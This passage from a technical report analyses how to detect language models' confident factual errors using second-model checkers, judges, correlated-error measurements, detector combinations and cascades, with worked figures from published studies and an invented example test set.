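On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the answering model's entropy. Asking the checker whether the answer was true worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60 across four tests. Comparing the checker's own answer with the answering model's did better, at 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on school math problems, but it takes more computation. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The AUROCs cover all errors, so they don't measure recall on confident ones.

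A checker whose knowledge has gaps similar to the answering model's can be worse than no checker. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the surprise score had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. On TriviaQA, the score generally worked better when the checker was much more accurate than the answering model, but on MMLU the difference in accuracy didn't matter.

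Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, came closer to testing confident errors. They sampled answers from five models of similar size and computed

disagreement = (similarity among the model's own samples) − (similarity to the other models' samples)

Among the 5% of answers whose samples varied least, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement than right ones. This comparison appropriately uses right and wrong answers that are about equally consistent. But it pools ten tasks, from trivia to summarization, so the mix of tasks may explain some of the difference. It also doesn't give recall at a threshold.

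Some methods use a second model but never call it on confident errors. To save computation, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, call the second model only when the first model's consistency is in a middle range. Their method accepts highly consistent answers immediately, so it misses any error that every sample repeats, as does a search triggered by uncertainty.

### A second model as judge

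A judge reads the answer and rates it. Chauhan predicts that an independently trained one can catch the Entrenched errors (repeated and probable) that output signals miss. Chauhan had each of three models rate its own answers, and had the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate them too. The AUROCs over all errors were:

| Answering model and questions | Best of eleven scores from the answering model | Itself as judge | Best other judge |
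|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, PopQA | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PopQA | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

In every row, the best outside judge did better than the model judging itself. It also beat the sampling and probability scores of Llama, the weakest of the three answering models, but not those of GPT-4o or Gemini. Llama 3 8B was the best judge of GPT-4o's PopQA answers, so a judge can be useful without being the stronger model.

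These scores don't test the prediction, because they mix Entrenched errors with all the others. But for Llama's TriviaQA answers, the published disagreement counts are detailed enough to work out recall. Of Llama's 205 errors, 35 were Entrenched. The GPT-4o judge, which has the highest AUROC in the table (0.84), flagged 133 of the other 170 errors (78%) but only 4 of the 35 Entrenched ones (11%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 26%).

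This judge appears to miss nearly all the errors that only it was supposed to be able to catch, but some of the 35 may be correct answers that the grader marked wrong. The grader accepted a TriviaQA answer only if it contained the reference wording, and a good judge should not flag a correct answer that is worded differently. Checking the 35 answers by hand would show how many are wrong. On PopQA, where the grader accepted alternative names, the judge caught about 20 of Llama's Entrenched errors, but the total number of such errors isn't available.

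On the 500 unanswerable questions, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.58 for Llama's answers and 0.53 for GPT-4o's and Gemini's. Chauhan explains this by saying that the judges lack the same knowledge that the answering models lack. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge doesn't need to know the answer to recognize that nobody knows it. A fairer test would ask the judge whether the question can be answered before showing it the response. Chauhan recommends sending unanswerable questions to refusal or retrieval before any scoring, which requires a system that can recognize them.

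### Models that share training data share errors

One objection to using a second model is that it probably learned from much the same web pages and so picked up the same misconceptions. The largest measurement, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

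Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a checker from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. For example, one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

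Models' errors can overlap even more on specialized questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These percentages seem to contradict the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, but they have different denominators. The leaderboard figures count only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted every self-consistent error of one model, including those where the checker was right. For a checker,

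share of errors repeated = (share of them the checker also gets wrong) × (share of those with the same wrong answer)

If a checker also gets 40% of the answering model's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on half of those, it repeats 20% of the model's errors. A stronger checker might get only 20% of those questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on three quarters of them, so it repeats 15%. The stronger checker is better even though a larger share of its wrong answers match the answering model's. Multiple-choice questions make matches more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers.

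The best evidence on confident errors comes from a small experiment by Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions:

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

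The chance level accounts for each model's tendency to choose certain options. The overlap is statistically clear for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both gave it in most of their samples, so many of these are confident errors. GPT-4.1 was right about 48% of the time, which implies about 24 errors in the test. Comparing its answers with Opus's would then miss about a quarter of those errors, and comparing them with Haiku's or Sonnet's would miss about two fifths. Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since on one question all four models chose the same option and the key listed another.

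Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

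Choosing a checker from another family seems to help only a little. For two models that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues write the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead reduces it to 6.3%. In the reported measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share didn't fall at all. Accuracy on the questions at hand is therefore a better reason to choose a checker than its being from a different family.

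### Measuring the shared errors on one's own data

To find out how many confident errors a checker shares, the evaluator should have it answer the same questions without seeing the original answers. In the invented test set with 90 confident errors and 560 confident right answers, the result might be:

| Checker's own answer | Confident errors | Confident right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 18 | 476 |
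| Different | 72 | 84 |

The checker gives the same wrong answer for 18 of the 90 errors, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. Comparing answers can't catch these, so recall can't exceed 80%. Flagging every answer on which the models differ reaches that limit but also flags 15% of the right answers. To lower the false-alarm rate to 10%, the evaluator can rank the answers by the probability the checker gives them, or by how many of its samples disagree.

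Other overlap measures answer different questions. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) defines two that are easy to compute:

- error Jaccard = (questions both models got wrong) / (questions at least one got wrong)
- same-wrong rate = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions both got wrong)

Suppose the checker is right on 45 of the 90 errors, gives a different wrong answer on 27, and gives the same wrong answer on the other 18. It would miss those 18, or 20% of the errors. The same-wrong rate is twice that, 40%, if it is calculated only over the 45 errors that the checker also got wrong.

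A person should look up the 18 shared errors before counting them as the checker's misses, because both models may be right when they agree with each other but not with the reference. If 6 of the 18 answers are correct, 84 real errors remain, and the checker shares 12 of them, or 14%.

A judge that reads the original answer needs its own test on the same errors, with recall computed separately for shared errors, which the judge also makes when it answers alone, and unshared ones. If it misses mainly shared errors, it probably lacks the knowledge to catch them, and a more accurate model may help. If it also misses many unshared errors, it is accepting answers it would not have given itself, and having it answer the question before it sees the original answer may raise recall.

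Without labels, an evaluator can find only some of the shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But two models with the same stable misconception will accept the false claim and reject the true one, so neither contradicts itself. The method is likely to miss these shared errors, which matter most here.

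## Testing whether a combination catches what single methods miss

No family of detectors catches nearly all confident errors at a false-alarm rate that most reviewers could tolerate, so it makes sense to run several together. Two detectors that each catch half of the errors might together catch all of them, or only half if they catch the same ones. Their separate recall figures don't show how much they overlap, particularly when the figures come from papers that used different errors. The evaluator has to run the detectors on the same answers and count the errors that at least one of them catches.

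### Tabulating who flags what

1. Run every detector on one set of hand-checked confident errors and one set of confident right answers, using thresholds from separate questions.
2. Record which detectors flag each answer.
3. From the errors, compute *union recall*, the share that at least one detector flags. Also count each detector's *unique catches*, which are the errors that it alone flags, and the errors that no detector flags.
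4. From the right answers, compute the share that at least one detector flags. This is the combination's false-alarm rate.
5. Compare the combination with each detector alone at that same false-alarm rate.

Suppose an evaluator runs a probe and a retrieval verifier on the 90 confident errors in the invented test set, each at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Verifier flags | Verifier misses | Total |
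|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Probe misses | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Together, the probe and the verifier catch 65 of the 90 errors, a union recall of 72%. The probe catches 15 that the verifier misses, the verifier catches 20 that the probe misses, and both miss another 25. A person should read those 25, because they may show which detector to add next.

A detector's unique catches depend on which other detectors it is compared with. Sequence probability and final-layer entropy probably flag many of the same answers, so each would have few unique catches while the other is included. An evaluator who dropped both for that reason could miss many errors, so it is safer to remove one detector at a time and recount the unique catches. Six detectors allow 57 combinations of two or more. Using the test errors to pick the best combination would overstate its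 recall, so the evaluator should pick it on separate errors.

### The independence reference

If two detectors with recalls r_A and r_B missed errors independently of each other, their union recall would be

r_A + r_B − r_A · r_B

If the probe and the verifier caught errors independently, together they would catch 0.50 + 0.56 − 0.28 = 0.78 of the errors, or 70. They catch only 65, because they share 30 catches instead of the expected 25.

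A shortfall like this is normal, since some errors are easier to detect than others. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of the easier half of the errors and 20% of the harder half. Each has a recall of 50%, so the reference is 75%. But even if the detectors are independent within each half, their union recall is 66%. A result below the reference therefore doesn't show that two detectors use the same signal, and the pair may still be worth running. A result clearly above it would suggest that they tend to catch different errors.

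### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

Adding a detector can never lower union recall. Even one that flags 10% of answers at random would catch four or five of the 45 errors that the probe misses. But an added detector can also flag more right answers. The probe and the verifier each flag 56 of the 560 confident right answers. If they never flag the same one, the pair flags 112, or 20%. If they both flag six of the same answers, about as many as expected by chance, the pair flags 106, or 19%.

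The pair should therefore be compared with a single detector that is also allowed about 20%. Suppose the probe alone catches 58 errors at that rate, so adding the verifier catches 7 more errors, not 20. Even that gain could be due to chance. If the pair catches 15 errors that the looser probe misses but misses 8 that the probe catches, a sign test gives p = 0.21.

The verifier should also be tested alone at a threshold that flags 20% of right answers. If its scores followed bell curves, it would catch about 65 errors, and the combination would catch no more. But a verifier often can't rank the answers for which it found no evidence. If its extra flags fell at random on the remaining answers, it would catch only about 54 errors. The evaluator has to run the verifier at 20% to know which estimate is closer. An operator with a fixed amount of reviewing time can instead tighten both thresholds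 until the pair flags 10% of right answers, then compare the pair with each detector at 10%.

Published counts show how much this comparison can matter. Chauhan gives enough detail to reconstruct the union of two detectors on 500 answers by Llama 3 8B to TriviaQA, covering all errors and not just confident ones:

| | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions among samples | 142 of 205 (69%) | 58 of 295 (20%) |
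| P(True) | 147 of 205 (72%) | 64 of 295 (22%) |
| Either | 170 of 205 (83%) | 93 of 295 (32%) |

If the scores followed bell curves, either detector alone would catch about 81% of the errors at a 32% false-alarm rate. The union's gain in recall would then be closer to 2 points than to the 11 or more it appears to add.

The 35 errors that both detectors miss are Llama's Entrenched errors, and adding the GPT-4o judge would catch only 4 of them.

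### Why disagreement is not the same as gain

Chauhan measures how well two detectors complement each other by the share of errors that exactly one of them flags. Llama's two detectors disagree on 51 of the 205 errors, a share of 0.25. The share ranges from 0.04 to 0.57 across pairs of detectors drawn from sampling scores, probability scores and judges, on twelve combinations of model and dataset.

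If D is this disagreement, the union's gain over the better detector is

gain in recall = ½ · (D − |r_A − r_B|)

so disagreement produces a gain only to the extent that it exceeds the difference in recall. A test by Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, comes close to the extreme case. They planted one error in each of 95 proofs and compared a judge that reads the whole proof with Theoria, a system that rewrites it as small steps and checks the justification for each. Theoria caught 90 errors and the judge caught 79. They disagreed on 13, but Theoria was right on 12 of those, so adding the judge raises the total only from 90 to 91.

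The formula also ignores false alarms. A detector that flags half of all answers at random will disagree with any other detector on about half of the errors, which is more than most of Chauhan's pairs do. High disagreement can therefore mean that a detector adds useful information or that it flags answers mostly at random.

Chauhan's ensembles give no sign that more disagreement between scores brings more improvement. The judge disagreed most with the other scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash's TriviaQA answers (0.50 and 0.57), where the best ensemble improved on the judge's AUROC by 0.035, from 0.658 to 0.693. Disagreement on Llama's answers was less than half as large, yet the gain was 0.051, from 0.888 to 0.939. The intervals are too wide to rank the two gains.

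Similar caution applies to the complementarity scores that Su and colleagues use to argue for combining hallucination detection with fact verification. When they paired a method from each field, exactly one of the two was right on 43% of answers on average, compared with 32% and 38% for pairs within a field. An oracle that always chose the right method would have been 14 points more accurate than the better of the two, compared with 10 to 12 points within a field. But two independent coin flips would score higher on both measures, at 50% and 25 points. Cross-field pairs do beat coin flips on a third measure, with one method right in an average of 63% of the cases where the other is wrong, compared with 50% for coins. This is better evidence that the fields complement each other, but all three measures cover all errors, not just confident ones, and none measures how many a usable combination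 would catch.

### One model reviewing twice, or two models reviewing once

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most careful comparison of union recall at equal effort, using code and document review. It used 30 pieces written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Reviewers received a piece without the conversation that produced it and listed the errors they found. A program then matched their findings to the planted errors.

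| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews together found 85 errors and missed another 65. Both reviews found 35 of the 85, an overlap of 41.2%. The combined total is lower than the about 96 expected if their detections were independent, but the mixed pair still caught more errors than two Claude reviews did, by 14 points (95% interval 7 to 22).

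However, a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer, not because the two models differ. Song tested this by pairing two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where every call succeeded, the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The interval for that difference runs from −2 to 10 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero.

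The headline figures also come from the best of Claude's three rounds of review, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. Mixed pairs still found more across all the runs, with 45% to 57% of the errors compared with 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro to the best mixed pair found only two more errors.

Equal effort here means an equal number of calls, so the number of false alarms may differ. Reviews by either kind of model averaged three to four findings that matched no planted error, though some of these may have been real defects. Song doesn't report how many such findings each pair produced. The matching program also credits a finding that names the right line but describes a different problem, which favors reviewers that list more findings.

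Song's reanalysis of another benchmark, which has several models' verdicts on 649 wrong responses and 251 right ones, shows why the missing false-alarm counts matter. Union recall was only 0.5 points higher for reviews from two different models than for two reviews from the same model (interval −1.2 to 2.2). Whenever mixing models changed recall, it changed false alarms in the same direction, as moving a single detector's threshold would.

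These errors were planted, not confident errors, so Claude might have recognized many of them as mistakes on a fresh reading. A model reviewing its own confident errors has already given the same wrong answer repeatedly, so a second review by that model may add less than it did here, and a different model may help more. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on errors selected for confidence.

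### Any flag, or a majority

With three or more detectors, the evaluator can flag an answer when any detector flags it, when most do, or only when all do. Saldivar and Slivinski compared Theoria with two judges, Claude Opus and a GPT-based one, on an AI system's answers to 185 expert-level questions. By their count, 30 of the answers were wrong. Each method certified 105 answers, and treating the rest as flagged gives approximately these results, again for all errors:

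| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 22 or 23 of 30 | 57 or 58 of 155 (37%) |
| Any of the three flags | 28 of 30 | 90 of 155 (58%) |
| At least two flag | 23 of 30 | 53 of 155 (34%) |
| All three flag | 15 of 30 | 30 of 155 (19%) |

Flagging an answer on any vote catches 93% of the errors but withholds more than half of the right answers. If a judge's scores followed bell curves, a single judge with its threshold adjusted to match each rule's false-alarm rate would catch 26 or 27 errors for the "any" rule, 21 or 22 for the majority rule, and 16 or 17 for the unanimous rule. The number of errors each rule catches is within about two of the single judge's.

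The paper presents its methods as strongly complementary because, of the 15 errors that at least one method missed, 13 were caught by another. All three methods missed the other two, which contradicts the paper's statement that no problem is missed by both methods in a pair. Theoria and the Opus judge missed two errors in common, about as many as expected if each missed 8 of 30 independently. Theoria and the GPT-based judge missed four in common, about twice the expected number. These counts are too small to establish much about either pair.

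A majority vote can also be worse than its best member. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people label 800 responses from real user conversations and found hallucinations in 251. Six open models then classified the same responses. Qwen3-32B alone had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 63.9. The best majority vote, which combined it with Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 62.7.

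Converted to this report's measures, the vote's results were 165 errors caught and 110 false alarms, compared with 162 and 94 for Qwen alone. A vote of five models did worse than Qwen alone on both measures, catching 145 errors and raising 96 false alarms.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the models make correlated errors, and the figures support this. If the three judges had erred independently, their vote would have flagged 68% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others, but it flagged 66% and 20%. The correlation therefore hurt the vote mainly through shared false alarms. Some of these false alarms may be labeling mistakes, since the human annotators agreed only moderately. The study covers all errors, including responses that ignored the user's request, and did not sort them by confidence.

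### Matching detectors to types of error

Voting treats every detector as equally relevant to every error. Tong and colleagues argue instead that errors come in four types, each of which gives an advantage to different detectors. They sort errors by two measurements. The first, p, is how strongly the model prefers the right answer when a separate test asks for the underlying fact. The second is how many of six new answers to the original prompt are wrong. The rules for their scientist questions and TriviaQA are:

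| Type | What goes wrong | Rule | Detectors that should suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model doesn't know the fact | p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Uncertainty scores, probes, and outside evidence if available |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | p below 0.25 | Outside evidence |
| Context distraction | The model knows the fact, but the prompt leads it to another answer | p above 0.75, with 5 or 6 wrong | Keyword removal, or probes if the distraction is spread over several steps |
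| Unstable inference | The model knows the fact but reasons inconsistently | p above 0.75, with 2 to 4 wrong | Uncertainty scores and probes |

The mix of error types varies between question sets. Of 500 errors on TriviaQA, 48% were cases of wrong knowledge and 37% were knowledge deficits. Of 471 errors on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 47% were context distractions, and knowledge deficits and unstable inference together made up 41%. The tests of knowledge differ between the sets, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

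Wrong knowledge and context distraction are the types most likely to produce confident errors. Tong and colleagues expect a model with wrong knowledge to be confident and consistent, and their rule for distraction requires the model to be wrong almost every time. To catch confident errors, a team might therefore try combining retrieval verification, which suits wrong knowledge, with keyword removal, which suits distraction.

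An error's type doesn't determine whether the model was confident, though. A model can repeat a guess about something it doesn't know, and the rule for wrong knowledge doesn't check whether the answer repeats. Sorting errors by type also requires the answer key, so an operator can't route live questions this way. The predicted matches don't always hold either, as keyword removal's high AUROC on TriviaQA showed.

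### Training a weighting

A trained combination can use the strength of each detector's score and not only whether it flags. The simplest version is

score = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + w_k · s_k

where logistic regression chooses the weights from labeled answers. The weights should come from the confident subset. If the training data contain all errors, an uncertainty score will earn a large weight by catching the easy ones, then contribute almost nothing where the samples all agree.

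The detectors must also score answers they did not train on. A probe can look almost perfect on its own training examples, so weights fitted to those examples would give it too much influence. Tong and colleagues avoided this by dividing the training data into five parts and scoring each part with detectors trained on the other four. They fitted the weights to those scores and tested the combination on questions they had not used for training or fitting.

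On GSM8K, combining keyword removal with SelfCheckGPT in this way gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT alone. Combining keyword removal with a probe raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.014 over the better of the two. A gain on GSM8K fits the theory, because large shares of its errors are distraction errors and errors that uncertainty scores are suited to catching. On the scientist questions, adding SelfCheckGPT did not help. On TriviaQA, training one classifier on the features of both keyword removal and the probe lowered the AUROC for Qwen from 0.90 to 0.87, so even a trained combination can do worse than the better method alone.

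An unweighted average of scores needs no additional labels. Su and colleagues averaged the scores of detectors and verifiers, and also tried running them in sequence. In ten of their twelve tests, at least one of five hybrids beat all 17 individual methods. Across all twelve tests, averaging the scores from length-normalized entropy and the language-model verifier gave a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for entropy alone and 0.65 for the verifier alone.

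The unanswerable questions show how little weighting can do when every signal is weak. Chauhan compared the best judge alone with three ensembles, choosing the judge on half of the answers and testing on the other half. On those questions, the AUROCs were:

| Answering model | Best judge | Judge and probability score | Judge and sampling score | Weighted average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
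| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

No ensemble exceeded 0.61, and the weighted average was the worst choice for all three models. Chauhan concludes that no choice of weights would help, but a test of three ensembles can't show that. The interval around the 0.61 also extends about 0.13 either way, because the models expressed uncertainty so few times. Still, these questions are the study's closest thing to a set of confident errors, since most of the answers looked safe on both scores that define Chauhan's grid.

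Ensembles did better on ordinary questions, beating the judge in all six tests on TriviaQA and PopQA. But the judge is sometimes a weak baseline. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the best ensemble had an AUROC of 0.64 on the test half, while P(True) alone had 0.675 on the full set.

Each of these weighted combinations was tested on all errors or on unanswerable questions. The main result on errors selected for confidence comes from Tan and colleagues, whose cross-model probe combines weighted probes on two models. It raised the mean AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. Where they tested the larger model's probe alone, it accounted for most or all of the gain.

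### Cascades

Running every detector on every answer can cost too much. In a *cascade*, a low-cost detector decides which answers get a more expensive check. The invented probe and verifier could work together in several ways on the 650 confident answers. The table assumes that their false alarms overlap only by chance, and that the verifier catches 5 of the 13 errors that the probe adds when its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 20%:

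| Rule | Errors flagged, of 90 | Right answers flagged, of 560 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone at 10% | 45 | 56 | 0 |
| Probe alone at 20% | 58 | 112 | 0 |
| Verifier alone | 50 | 56 | 650 |
| Flag if the probe flags; otherwise search and let the verifier decide | 65 | 106 | 549 |
| Search if the probe flags at 10%; the verifier decides | 30 | 6 | 101 |
| Search if the probe flags at 20%; the verifier decides | 35 | 12 | 170 |
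| Search if the samples disagree; the verifier decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the probe flag answers directly keeps the full union recall but saves few searches, because most answers still go to the verifier. Using the verifier to confirm the probe's flags avoids most of the searches and nearly all of the false alarms, but it lowers recall. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, because at a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe alone would catch about 20 errors if its scores followed normal distributions, while the cascade with the looser probe catches 35. A combination can therefore be more useful for removing false alarms than for finding more errors.

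Like retrieval triggered by uncertainty, the cascade in the last row runs a search only when the samples disagree, so it catches no confident errors, however good the verifier is.

Drawing fresh samples reduces this problem slightly. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of draws, five new samples will all repeat it 59% of the time, and the cascade will run a search in the other 41% of cases. The more consistently a model repeats an error, the less likely the cascade is to check it.

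The sequential hybrid from Su and colleagues reverses the usual order by searching for evidence on every answer first. The verifier then returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information", and the system uses entropy only when there is not enough information. The hybrid's mean AUROC over the twelve tests was 0.76, the highest of their hybrids.

Entropy may not account for all of that gain. On Llama's PopQA answers, the verifier alone scored 0.49, entropy alone scored 0.59, and their average scored 0.54, but the sequence scored 0.81. Much of the improvement may come from giving the verifier an option for insufficient evidence, which it did not have when tested alone. Running the sequence with a constant score in place of entropy would show how much entropy adds.

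This system can still miss confident errors when the search finds nothing, because the fallback then passes answers with low entropy. A probe or a second model would be a more promising fallback for those answers, since neither depends on the answering model's visible uncertainty. An operator who already flags uncertain answers can run searches only on the confident ones. In the full invented test set, this reduces the number of searches from 1,000 to 650. If that is still too many, the operator can use the probe to choose which of the 650 answers to search.
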